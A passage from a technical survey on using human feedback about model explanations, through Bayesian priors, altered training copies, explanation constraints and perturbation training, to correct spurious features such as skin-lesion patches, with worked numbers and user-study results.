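Other kinds of knowledge had less effect on accuracy. A rule that a pendulum with friction cannot gain energy reduced violations from 0.032 to 0.0025, but prediction error was slightly higher, at 0.0041 instead of 0.0036. The 18,000 labelled examples were already enough for accurate predictions. A clinical rule about when to treat low blood pressure in intensive care changed almost nothing.

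The knowledge concerns functions, but the prior is still a distribution over weights, so it fits only one architecture. To transfer it, Sam and colleagues adjust a prior for the new network until networks drawn from the two priors give similar outputs on unlabelled examples. This works even when the original knowledge loss is no longer available, for instance because a hospital cannot share the data behind its clinical rules. On Decoy MNIST, a standard prior gave a φ of 0.50 in the larger network and 0.26 in the smaller one, so the same prior on individual weights again implied larger gradients in a wider network. With transferred priors, φ was below 0.03.

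With a Gaussian process, which needs no weights, the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Differentiation is a linear operation, so the slopes belong to the same joint distribution, and we can condition on "the slope is zero here" exactly. With the common covariance

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

the covariance between the value at x and the slope at x′ is k(x, x′) × (x − x′)/ℓ², where ℓ is the length scale.

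Let x be the area of a coloured patch, and suppose we take a dermatologist's reply as an observation that the slope of f is zero at x = 0. The table gives our uncertainty about the effect that matters in practice, the change f(1) − f(0) when someone adds a patch.

| Length scale | Standard deviation before the observation | Standard deviation after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
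| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The observation removes most of the uncertainty when the function varies slowly and almost none when it varies quickly, which agrees with the result Heo and colleagues proved for several inputs. But the change f(1) − f(0) is also linear in the function, so we could condition on its being zero instead. That would rule out any effect of adding the patch, whatever the length scale. If the dermatologist means that adding the patch has no effect, we should observe this change rather than a slope.

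Gaussian processes are less convenient for encoding other kinds of knowledge. Sam and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to write fairness, for example, into a covariance function. In their comparison on Decoy MNIST, the network whose prior imitated a Gaussian process had the largest background gradients (φ = 1.54), because its prior encoded smoothness but no information about the background.

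### The explanation itself

The fourth object is a separate, simpler model fitted to the network's outputs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (2019) compares it with a prior that favours interpretable models, which changes the model learned from the data. A separate model leaves the network's predictions unchanged and only has to approximate them. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) takes this approach, extending LIME to explain models whose predictions are probability distributions.

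Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, reduce the random variation between LIME's explanations of the same prediction by giving the linear model's coefficients a Gaussian prior. For a single standardised feature, the posterior mean is

[λ / (λ + αwn)] × μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] × β̂.

Here β̂ is the coefficient estimated from n perturbed samples, w is the weight those samples get for being close to the example, and α is the precision of the linear fit. The prior estimate of the coefficient is μ₀, with precision λ. The formula is a weighted average of μ₀ and β̂, in which λ works like a number of samples seen in advance. The perturbations alone determine the explanation when λ is zero, and the prior dominates when λ is much larger than αwn.

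In the three-input skin model, for example, a linear model fitted to all eight ways of keeping or removing the inputs for the suspicious lesion beside a patch has coefficients of 0.23 for outline, 0.12 for darkness and −0.65 for the patch. Someone could then use the dermatologist's reply that the patch is irrelevant as a prior on the patch's coefficient, with μ₀ = 0, and leave the other coefficients alone.

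| Prior precision, relative to the perturbed samples | Patch coefficient | Agreement with the dermatologist's mask | Model's probability of malignancy with / without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.65 | 35% | 0.27 / 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 52% | 0.27 / 0.95 |
| 9 | −0.07 | 84% | 0.27 / 0.95 |
| 99 | −0.01 | 98% | 0.27 / 0.95 |

Agreement rises from 35 to 98 per cent, but the model still classifies the lesion as benign because of the patch. The explanation would appear to follow the dermatologist's correction, so the dermatologist would have no reason to object again.

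A prior on the explanation should describe what the model does, but the dermatologist's reply described what it ought to do. Zhao and colleagues call choosing a prior to get explanations that look good to users "cheating", and write that "we cannot rig a prior to get a result we like".

Their own priors come from other evidence about the model. In one experiment, they used Grad-CAM heatmaps as the prior for explaining image classifiers. They measured faithfulness by how quickly the prediction changed when they removed or restored the most important regions. When LIME had between about 100 and 400 perturbed samples, the combination was more faithful than either Grad-CAM or LIME alone. In another experiment, an attacker had trained road-sign classifiers to respond to a hidden trigger, so the researchers knew which part of the image caused the error. They used the output of a program that searches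 for such triggers as the prior. The overlap between the highlighted area and the true trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.385 with LIME alone to 0.406 with the prior for one attack, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. For the first attack, the program's guess had not overlapped the trigger at all, so a prior that was wrong in detail did no harm, probably because it pointed to a place nearby.

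The prior also made repeated explanations more alike, but this is weak evidence of quality, because a prior that outweighs the samples gives the same explanation every time, whatever the model does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, use a prior for a different purpose. Their BayesLIME method centres every coefficient's prior on zero. Its posterior mean is identical to the coefficient from LIME's regularised regression, but it adds a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability. Across 13 data groups, 95 per cent intervals computed from 100 perturbations contained the reference value between 91 and 97 per cent of the time. The same approach applied to KernelSHAP, a related attribution method, gave 88 to 98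 per cent. With strong priors, the intervals were unreliable.

The reference value in this test was the method's own result with 10,000 perturbations, so the intervals measure the noise from using too few perturbations. A linear model may also describe the network poorly, however many perturbations are used. Slack and colleagues estimate that misfit separately, through the linear model's error term. Their intervals can help a user decide how long to run LIME before giving feedback. Halving the width takes about four times as many perturbations. For images of the digit 4, the number needed for a given precision ranged from 200 to several thousand.

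### Attributions that vary because the weights do

BayesLIME's uncertainty remains even when the network is fixed. A posterior over weights adds uncertainty about which network the data support. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* draws many sets of weights from the posterior and computes a heatmap for each, using any existing attribution method.

The simplest summary is the average heatmap. For gradients and integrated gradients, it equals the attribution of the average prediction at almost every input, because differentiating an average gives the average of the derivatives. A program can therefore explain the sampled networks one at a time instead of holding them all in memory.

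But the average can describe a network that has low posterior probability. After the dermatologist's reply, the lesion setting had a posterior probability of 0.82 and the patch setting 0.18. Suppose the attribution on the patch is 0 under the first and −0.8 under the second. The average is −0.14, which looks like slight reliance on the patch, although the network relies on it either heavily or not at all. A user who sees only the average might reasonably ignore the patch, despite an 18% chance that it decides the prediction.

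Adding an error bar to each feature is of limited help because separate error bars don't show how the weights are correlated. In the regression with two identical inputs and no feedback, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.72, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.91. Because of this correlation, a reply about either input is also informative about the other.

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* offers two ways to show more than the average. The first uses quantiles of the sampled attributions to draw an "intersection" map of features that the sampled networks share and a "union" map that adds features only some of them use. In the skin example, a strict intersection would omit the patch, while a broad union would include it. The second method clusters similar heatmaps and displays the average of each cluster. For one picture of trousers, the heatmaps from a small network formed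 seven clusters, and the size of each cluster indicated how much of the posterior it represented. This could help with feedback, because a person could reject one cluster of explanations and accept another.

The groups are only as reliable as the posterior approximation, and variational inference may already have dropped the peak whose networks rely on the patch. A clustering algorithm can also divide one continuous spread of heatmaps into several groups, so finding seven groups does not establish that there are seven ways of reaching a prediction. The 2021 preprint concluded that Bayesian neural networks implicitly use several prediction strategies. The version published in 2025 more cautiously presents the variety of explanations as a way to explore how the reasons for a prediction may differ between sampled networks.

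### Where the priors come from

Experts are the natural source of priors over the first three objects, but they can state some of these priors much more easily than others. A geneticist can give a plausible range for the number of relevant variants, or look up the signal strength in an earlier study. A dermatologist can mask a patch. Cui and colleagues and Sam and colleagues both use an algorithm to translate what the expert provides into weights.

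Masking thousands of examples is expensive, so some researchers use the trained model's own attributions instead. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes the usual procedure for text classifiers, which is to train a model, compute its attributions on the training data and use them as targets in a second round of training. The paper notes that such targets inherit the first model's biases. A Bayesian would also object that the targets come from the same labels that the second model will learn from. In the regression with two identical inputs, the model's own attributions are 0.476 for both. If we feed these back as observations with a precision of 10, the means don't change, but the variance of the difference between the weights falls from 2 to 0.18. The posterior now favors equal weights much more strongly, although the attributions added no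 information about the inputs.

The same paper examines scores that LIME and SHAP extract from a large language model to guide a smaller one. On a dataset of customers' banking questions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, so using both added little. They also tended to highlight words shared by similar classes, which were the classes an ordinarily trained model already confused. Requests to check an alarm and to set one both contain "alarm", but "check" distinguishes them.

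The proposed remedy, called Class-Aware Attribution Prior, gives the language model the task instructions and the full list of classes along with the text. A program then hides random words and records how the probability of the correct class changes. A regularised linear regression turns these changes into a score for each word, as in LIME. The method combines these scores with those from LIME and the small model's integrated gradients, by taking their average or maximum for each word, and trains the small model to match the combined scores. The paper reports better accuracy, interpretability and resistance to adversarial changes on three datasets.

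These scores describe what a language model relies on, and nobody has checked whether it should. If the language model relies on a spurious word, the small model will learn to do the same. Taking the maximum keeps a high score even when the other two sources disagree. The method also treats the scores as fixed targets and doesn't measure how reliable they are.

The alternative is to ask the language model directly for its beliefs. Skinner and colleagues did this for regression in 2026, as did Zou and Liu, and both groups relied on the labels to limit the damage from misleading answers. That safeguard is weaker for spurious features, because the training labels cannot correct a prior that wrongly favours the patch.

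## Turning feedback into training examples or constraints

A person who calls a feature irrelevant also claims that changing it should not change the correct label. Several methods use this claim directly, without assigning a probability to the feedback. They add altered training examples, exclude models that break a rule, or train the model to keep its predictions stable when the marked region changes. All of these methods still make probabilistic assumptions, which determine how much the feedback counts.

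### Copies with one feature changed

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) presents CAIPI, a version of the cycle of explanation and correction that uses altered examples. CAIPI selects informative examples, such as those close to the model's decision boundary, and explains the model's predictions with LIME. For each feature in the explanation that the person marks as irrelevant, CAIPI makes c copies of the example, changes that feature in each copy and keeps the label. It then adds the example and its copies to the training data and refits the model.

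The new value can be random, a fixed alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. The last option fails when the value is the same throughout the class, as in Decoy MNIST, where the grey square has the same shade in every training picture of a given digit.

Copies help a linear classifier because the weight on the listed feature must be zero if two copies differ only in that feature and get the same score. Teso and Kersting show that this holds for any copies that lie exactly on the margin of a support vector machine (a linear classifier that keeps the two classes as far apart as possible).

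Their main experiment added a decoy square, as in Decoy MNIST, to a random corner of every picture in Fashion MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the shifted test set was 48.2 per cent without feedback, 82.1 per cent with one copy of each training picture, 85.1 per cent with three and 85.8 per cent with five. Most of the gain came from the first copy. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85.3 per cent. A program that knew the squares' locations made the corrections, so the experiment tested the effect of the copies but not how well annotators make corrections.

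The effect of the copies also depends on the model's prior. Teso and Kersting reused the small images in which a corner rule and a top-row rule both fit every label. Copies had little effect on a classifier with a squared penalty on its weights (corresponding to a Gaussian prior), which kept a mixture of the two rules. With an absolute-value penalty (corresponding to a Laplace prior), which favours using few features, the classifier moved towards whichever rule the feedback supported.

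CAIPI also relies on people noticing when an explanation is wrong. In a questionnaire about a learner classifying 3 × 3 images, 6 of 17 students thought it had learned the correct rule when they saw only its predictions. When the same predictions came with explanations, 11 students thought so if the explanations converged on the rule, and 2 did if they didn't.

### How much one reply counts

Refitting the model on the copies multiplies the likelihood by one factor for each copy:

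p(y | x, θ) × p(y | x̃₁, θ) × … × p(y | x̃_c, θ),

where x̃₁ to x̃_c are the altered versions of x. The logarithm of the added factors is c times the average log-likelihood of the label over the copies, so c plays the part of feedback strength.

One setting of the skin model relies on the lesion and the other on the patch. If CAIPI copies a benign photograph and removes the patch, the lesion setting gives the label "benign" a probability of 0.95, and the patch setting now gives it 0.05. One such copy multiplies the odds of the lesion setting by 19, and three copies multiply them by 6,859. Under the feedback model assumed earlier, the dermatologist's reply multiplied the odds by only 4.5. To match this, a single copy would need a weight of 0.51, and five copies would need a weight of 0.10 each. Teso and Kersting suggest giving copies less weight when the corrections are noisy, but they do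 not say how to calculate the weight from the annotator's error rate.

Copies also repeat the labels. In the regression with two identical inputs and label information T, suppose a person calls x₂ irrelevant. CAIPI then makes c copies of every example, replacing x₂ with random values that have a mean of zero and the same average square as before. On average, the copies add two pieces of evidence: an observation that w₂ is zero, with precision cT, and c repetitions of the original labels as a function of x₁ alone. The posterior for T = 10 is:

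| Feedback about x₂ | Mean of w₁ | Mean of w₂ | Variance of w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| One copy of each example | 0.938 | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| Five copies of each example | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Certainty that w₂ is zero | 0.909 | 0 | 0.091 |

With five copies, the variance of w₁ is less than a fifth of what it would be if we knew that w₂ was zero. This extra confidence is unjustified, because nobody has collected new labels. The copies do little harm if we only want the most probable weights, but they make a full posterior overconfident.

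Corrections can also carry too little probability mass to affect the refitted model's predictions. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this "catastrophic feedback forgetting". For instance, ten corrections with three copies each add only 30 examples to an archive of 20,000 photographs.

### Wrong labels and implausible images

When CAIPI changes a feature in a copy of an example, it keeps the label, which is correct only if the feature has no effect. In *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) let the person state how much a feature should contribute. If a house with a garage has a price of 300 and the garage should contribute 20, the copy without the garage gets a price of 280. CAIPI would keep the price at 300, which would push the garage's weight towards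 zero. In a linear model, one copy with the right contribution is enough to correct the weight.

This is similar to reporting a coefficient in a sparse regression, and just as demanding for the expert. In most of their experiments, Michiels and colleagues obtained the contributions from a model that already had the answers. They report that sample efficiency rose by more than 50 per cent in every experiment. Their own rough knowledge of who survived the Titanic also improved a model's predictions.

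An altered copy of an image may not look like a real example of its class. One version of CAIPI scales, rotates and shifts the part of the picture that the person marked as decisive. If this part is the horizontal bar of a seven, the result can look like a one but still be labelled "seven". *Bayesian CAIPI* (Slany, Scheele and Schmid, 2024) avoids such transformations by drawing copies from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image into a distribution over short numerical codes and a decoder turns a code into a distribution over images. The copies are samples from the decoder's distribution, and the classifier uses the codes instead of the pixels.

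Only the autoencoder is Bayesian. Each image's latent code has a prior, and the encoder approximates the posterior over that code by variational inference. The method computes no posterior over the classifier's weights and does not model how often the annotator is right. It still turns the annotator's reply into extra labelled examples, as in the original algorithm.

In a test on handwritten ones and sevens, *Bayesian CAIPI* was as accurate as CAIPI and ordinary deep learning, and gave better explanations than either. But realistic copies are not always the most useful. The skin archive has no photograph of a malignant lesion beside a patch, so an autoencoder trained on it would be unlikely to produce one.

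Programs made the corrections in much of this work, but Slany also reports a study in which two people made 1,600 annotations over 16 training runs. When the model made copies only for correct predictions with wrong explanations, accuracy on pictures of clothing was 95.6 per cent with no copies and 95.0 per cent with five, while accuracy on medical images was 96.0 per cent with no copies and 96.8 per cent with five. The overlap between the model's explanations and the regions people marked also showed no clear trend. The researchers had planted no spurious feature, and the models were already accurate without copies, so there was little to correct. In a separate analysis of random forests, Slany found that copies make the decision boundary more likely to move, but not necessarily in a helpful direction. He proposes not copying outliers.

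### Restricting the set of allowed models

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023), use feedback to decide which models are allowed. A loss φ(h, x) measures how badly model h breaks the person's rule on example x, and it is zero if the model complies. For a marked patch, φ could be the squared gradient on the patch's pixels. A model is allowed if

E[φ(h, x)] ≤ τ,

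where the average is over all the examples that the model might encounter and τ is a tolerance. Such a model satisfies the constraint "in expectation". It may break the rule badly on a few examples, provided the average stays low.

Nobody can check every possible example, so the algorithm computes the average on a random sample that people have marked. These examples don't need labels. If the set of possible models is not too flexible, the average on new examples will probably be close to the sample average, and larger samples reduce the gap.

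If feedback excludes most of the wrong models in advance, fewer labelled examples are needed to eliminate the rest. Suppose the set of allowed models is finite and contains one that makes no errors. By a standard bound, 20 × (ln N + 3.0) random labelled examples are enough to rule out, with 95 per cent probability, every model with an error rate above 5 per cent, where N is the number of models in the set. This comes to about 340 examples for a million models and 200 for a thousand.

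Sets of neural networks are infinite, so Pukdee and colleagues measure their size by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can match random labels. For linear models with many inputs and data spread evenly over a sphere, knowing the direction of the true weights to within an angle τ multiplies this complexity by about sin τ. The complexity is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. An angle of 30 degrees halves the complexity, so a quarter of the labels would give the same bound as the full set without knowing the direction.

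The bound compares the trained model with the best allowed model. If the rule is wrong or τ is too small, the best allowed model may be poor, and more labels of any kind will not help. In Bayesian terms, a strict constraint is a prior that gives every excluded model zero probability. The bound covers new data from the same source as the training data, so it explains how a constraint can reduce the number of labels needed, but not why it should improve accuracy on a shifted test set.

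Pukdee and colleagues took their training method from posterior regularisation, which Ganchev and colleagues described in 2010. Posterior regularisation searches for the distribution closest to the posterior, by KL divergence, among those that satisfy a constraint on an expected value. Suppose the labels leave the lesion and patch settings with a probability of 0.5 each, and we require the patch setting to have a probability of at most 0.1. The closest distribution gives 0.9 to the lesion setting and 0.1 to the patch setting. Bayes' rule would give the same result for a reply that is nine times as probable under the lesion setting as under the patch setting.

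The two methods differ when the labels favour the patch. If the labels give the patch setting a probability of 0.8, the constraint still reduces it to 0.1, as if the reply were 36 times as probable under the lesion setting. Bayes' rule with the original factor of nine would reduce it only to 0.31. The constraint gives the feedback whatever strength is needed to reach 0.1, whereas a likelihood sets that strength in advance and lets the labels affect the result.

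The training method alternates between two steps. The first is to look for an allowed model whose predictions on unlabelled examples are close to the current model's. The second is to train the current model on the labels and the allowed model's predictions. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues tried to recover a randomly generated two-layer network from 10 to 50 labelled examples, 1,000 unlabelled ones and the exact gradients at 20 points. Their method had the lowest error when labels were scarce. With more labels, ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions without a constraint, was equally accurate. Penalising gradient errors directly was less successful at enforcing the right gradients on new examples.

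Exact gradients are unrealistic, so they also classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews using approximate gradients from simple expert-written rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their method was the most accurate at most label counts, even though these gradients were noisy.

### Changing the marked region during training

Heo and colleagues proved that zero gradients at the training points keep the function's change small elsewhere only if the prior favours very smooth functions. In their Gaussian process, smoothness depends on s, the prior mean of 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the length scale. A large s allows the function to vary quickly. Their lower bound on the change is proportional to s, so reducing s lowers the bound, but it also makes the function smoother in the relevant input.

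Separate length scales for the two inputs would avoid this problem, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such parameters. A penalty on all the weights smooths the whole function and can make it too simple to fit the labels.

Their remedy is to change the masked features during training and require the correct label each time. They prove that the function's change is then at most

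2 × C × s × Δ × F,

where Δ is the greatest distance from any input to the nearest training point along the irrelevant feature, and F is the largest value of the function. C measures the gaps in training. It is the greatest distance, again along the irrelevant feature, from any input to one where the trained model has a low loss. If training leaves no gaps, C is zero and so is the bound, even if s is large.

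The simplest version adds random noise to the masked pixels. This is CAIPI with noisy copies, and the weight on their average loss has the same role as c. A stronger version searches for the change, up to a fixed size per pixel, that makes the correct label least probable, though the search can miss it. Teso and Kersting had already proposed something similar, which was to make only the copies that influence the current model.

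Interval bound propagation avoids the search by computing a guaranteed range for the output. In the three-input skin model, letting the patch area vary from 0 to 1 gives the suspicious lesion a score between −1 and 3. If the lesion is malignant, training uses the lower score, −1, which gives a malignancy probability of 0.27. Heo and colleagues recommend this method only for small networks, because it scales poorly.

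Training on the worst change does not correspond to an ordinary likelihood, because the label probabilities it uses need not add up to 1. The patch area that makes "malignant" least probable differs from the one that makes "benign" least probable, and the two lowest probabilities, 0.27 and 0.05, add up to only 0.32.

Random noise works poorly when the mask covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues analyse a regression in which D irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weight on the relevant feature is K/(K + D). With K = 10, this is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but 0.09 for a hundred, because the model can average the noisy features to recover the label. Adding the same random amount to every irrelevant feature would keep the weight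 at 0.91, because averaging would no longer cancel the noise.

The experiments included images of digits beside a coloured half-image that revealed the label, with the two halves swapped at random. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, with masks over the background, and the skin-lesion data. The table gives average percentage accuracy for the digits and worst-group percentage accuracy for the others.

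| Training method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search for the worst change | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On the digits, where half of every image was irrelevant, random noise helped little and only the combined methods solved the problem. The gradient penalty reduced the network's sensitivity to both halves. Interval bounds preserved its sensitivity to the digit but left it somewhat sensitive to the coloured half. Heo and colleagues chose the settings for this test using validation images in which the colours were already misleading. Someone correcting a real archive might not have such images.

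Results improved less on the skin lesion photographs. Combining the search with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on patch-free photographs of benign lesions from 55.9 to 69.6 per cent, but lowered it on photographs of malignant lesions from 79.6 to 70.4 per cent.

### A patch that can appear anywhere

Suppose patches can appear anywhere in a skin photograph and a person marks every one correctly. In the ISIC archive, only benign photographs contain patches, so all the masks are on benign photographs. Now consider a model that predicts "benign" if it detects either a patch or a benign-looking lesion:

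| Photograph | Correct label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion with a patch | Benign | Benign |
| The same photograph with the patch removed | Benign | Benign |
| Malignant lesion without a patch | Malignant | Malignant |
| Malignant lesion with a patch pasted in | Malignant | Benign |

The first and third rows are in the archive, and CAIPI can produce the second by changing the marked region. The model classifies all three correctly. Its prediction also stays correct under every perturbation inside the masks, because the benign lesion is enough to determine it. For the same reason, the model's gradient on the patch can be zero in every marked photograph, so a constraint on masked gradients does not exclude the model. Perfect masks therefore do not rule out a model that misses every cancer beside a patch.

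The network that Nauta and colleagues studied behaved somewhat like this. It still classified most benign photographs correctly without their patches, but it missed most cancers when patches were added beside them.

Ruling out such a model requires photographs like the one in the last row. With CAIPI, a program could paste patches into malignant photographs and keep the label. Each copy would test one patch position, although a convolutional network can partly generalise to others because it applies the same filters across the image.

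A constraint could instead require that pasting a patch at a random position hardly changes the output on average. This would also work with unlabelled photographs, but the average could hide a serious failure. If a patch changes the output from 1 to 0 at one position in a hundred and has no effect elsewhere, the average change is only 0.01.

Perturbation training might find this failure if it searched for the patch position that changes the prediction most. But the search would have to keep the patch off the lesion, because covering the lesion hides the evidence for the correct label.

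## Feedback that is mistaken or repeats what the model said

When applying Bayes' rule, we can multiply the likelihood of the labels by the likelihood of the feedback only if the labels and feedback are independent given the parameters. But a dermatologist who has seen the model's explanation may base part of the reply on it, and the explanation came from the labels. Multiplying then counts some of the labels twice. The dermatologist can also make a mistake, such as drawing a mask in the wrong place.

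### How a displayed explanation breaks independence

Once a person has seen output computed from the labels D, the probability of the reply f depends on D as well as on the parameters. The posterior becomes

p(θ | D, f) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ) p(f | θ, D).

If the person repeats what is on the screen, the reply is the same whatever θ is. The last factor is then constant, so the posterior should not change. An algorithm that assumes independence will update it anyway, as happened when the regression with two identical inputs was given its own attributions as observations and its posterior became more concentrated around equal weights.

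Most people will copy the explanation only some of the time. Suppose the dermatologist repeats it in half of all cases and otherwise judges independently. Without copying, the reply "the patch is irrelevant" has a probability of 0.9 under the lesion setting and 0.2 under the patch setting, a ratio of 4.5. If the explanation already gives the patch no weight, copying also produces this reply, so the probabilities become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. The ratio drops to 1.6, and the reply raises the probability of the lesion setting from 0.5 to 0.61 instead of 0.82. If the explanation highlights the patch, the same reply must be an independent judgment. Its probabilities are then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the ratio is still 4.5.

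Under this model of copying, a person's agreement with an explanation loses most of its weight as evidence, but an objection keeps its full weight. A mask drawn in response to an explanation is an objection, so methods that learn only from such masks are less prone to double counting than methods that also treat acceptance of an explanation as evidence.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) address this problem in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, a follow-up to their work on sparse regression. They point out that holding back a validation set does not solve it, because if someone adjusts the model after seeing its validation results, the validation data become a second training set.

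### Dividing out the displayed probability

Their correction applies to the spike-and-slab regression, where each variable has an inclusion probability. The system shows the person this probability, m, and the person answers with an estimate of their own, u. Daee and colleagues assume that the person has some private knowledge and combines it with the displayed number by Bayes' rule. In odds, this means

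u / (1 − u) = [m / (1 − m)] × [A / (1 − A)],

where A is the private evidence, on a scale on which 0.5 means none. The algorithm knows m and u, solves for A, and updates the model with A alone.

For the word "best" in reviews of kitchen products, the model showed 0.89 and participants answered 0.90 on average. An algorithm that treats the answer as new evidence multiplies odds of 8.1 by odds of 9 and gets a probability of 0.99. The correction instead divides 9 by 8.1, so the private evidence is a factor of only 1.1 (A = 0.53). Multiplying the model's odds by this factor gives an updated probability of 0.90, which matches the participants' answer.

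For "recommend", participants saw the model's estimate of 0.16 and answered 0.74. The answer's odds are 15 times the displayed odds, so A is 0.94 and the updated probability is 0.74. Without the correction, the probability would reach only 0.35, because the algorithm would treat 0.74 as mild support from someone who hadn't seen the model's estimate. The correction therefore gives less weight to feedback that agrees with the model and more to feedback that contradicts it.

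### The user study

Daee and colleagues tested the correction with 48 university students and researchers, who used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant to a product's rating. The model was trained on 500 reviews and tested on 4,649. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's estimates for the other, which was told so. Daee and colleagues excluded three people who left more than two thirds of the words unanswered or finished in under three minutes, leaving 23 participants who saw no estimates and 22 who did.

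| Feedback used | Mean squared error on the test set |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Raw answers from people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| Raw answers from people who saw estimates | 1.744 |
| The same answers after the correction | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the error for all 22 participants and increased the average benefit of their feedback by about 40 per cent. Twelve participants said they had considered the model's estimates for some words, and the correction helped them more than it helped the other ten.

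Raw answers were about equally useful with and without the estimates, so showing the estimates did no visible harm in this study. The correction may have helped largely by giving more weight to answers like the one for "recommend", where people knew something the model had missed.

Correlations between people's answers and the model's estimates suggest that people used the estimates they saw. The average correlation was 0.46 for people who saw the estimates and 0.33 for those who did not. After the correction, the first group's correlation fell to −0.017. Daee and colleagues take this as a sign of success, but zero is a questionable target. People who know which words matter should partly agree with a model that has learned the same thing from reviews, as those who saw no estimates did. If the correction had removed only the repetition, the correlation should have fallen to around 0.33. A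 value near zero suggests that it also removed some real knowledge.

### People who do not combine numbers by Bayes' rule

One objection is that people do not multiply odds in their heads. They tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Daee and colleagues concede that their sliders encourage anchoring and that it is unreasonable to assume people are completely rational.

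The correction handles pure copying correctly. If the answer equals the displayed number, A is exactly 0.5 and the model learns nothing. The correction goes wrong when people answer somewhere between their own opinion and the displayed number. For "disappointed", the model showed 0.99 and participants answered 0.96. These are close together on a slider, but the odds drop from 99 to 24. The correction therefore treats the answer as private evidence against the word (A = 0.20), even though the group that saw no estimates gave it 0.85.

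A person with independent reasons to think "disappointed" relevant should, by Bayes' rule, have answered above 0.99. An answer between 0.85 and 0.99 looks more like averaging. We can write a rival model of the user in which the logarithm of the answer's odds is a weighted average,

log-odds(u) = k × log-odds(m) + (1 − k) × log-odds(A),

and solve it for A in the same way. The table compares the two models, with k set by hand to 0.3 for illustration.

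| Word | Shown | Answered | Private evidence if people use Bayes' rule | Private evidence if people average | Answer from people shown no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| disappointed | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| heavy | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| line | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
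| good | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Averaging comes closer to the other group's answers for all six words. This is only suggestive, because the words are among the ten on which the two groups differed most, the figures are averages over people, and the group without estimates may have anchored on the slider's starting point of zero. But the study's design can help us choose between models of the user, because a random group that sees no estimates shows what people think unprompted. We could also use such a group to estimate k, which would otherwise be another feedback strength to guess.

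Feedback masks are harder to correct in this way because a mask contains no number to divide by. An algorithm would need to know how often people accept an explanation they would have rejected if they had thought about it. Researchers can measure this rate by showing people explanations that the researchers know are wrong.

### Whether people follow the explanations they see

Pesenti and colleagues provide such a measurement with experiments in which people confirmed or moved a fictitious classifier's box around a blurred face. The measurement is possible because the researchers decided where each box went. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 pictures, with six seconds for each picture. The box enclosed the face exactly in 24 pictures, overlapped it by a quarter in 8, and missed it in the other 8.

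Pesenti and colleagues scored each reply by how much of the true box the participant's box covered. The average score was 0.80 when the classifier's box was right and 0.69 when it was wrong. Anchoring could explain the difference, but so could imprecise dragging, since confirming a correct box gives a perfect score and moving a wrong one into place rarely does.

The overlap between the participants' final boxes and the classifier's wrong ones helps distinguish between these explanations. Even if participants had corrected every wrong box perfectly, the overlap would have averaged about 0.13, because half of the wrong boxes covered part of the face. It actually averaged 0.18 (0.14 for easy pictures and 0.22 for difficult ones). So people rarely left a wrong box in place, and did so mainly when they could not easily see the face. This is encouraging for explanatory interactive learning, but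 a spurious feature in a medical image may be hard to see, like the faces in the difficult pictures.

The experiment was designed mainly to test for order effects. Bayes' rule with independent replies gives the same posterior whatever order they arrive in, but the order in which people see right and wrong explanations could change the replies themselves. Earlier evidence was mixed. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw a system succeed first relied on it too much, and those who saw it fail first trusted it too little. Their participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct anything. Honeycutt and colleagues reported in 2020 that correcting a model lowered people's trust in it, and they found no effect of order across sessions.

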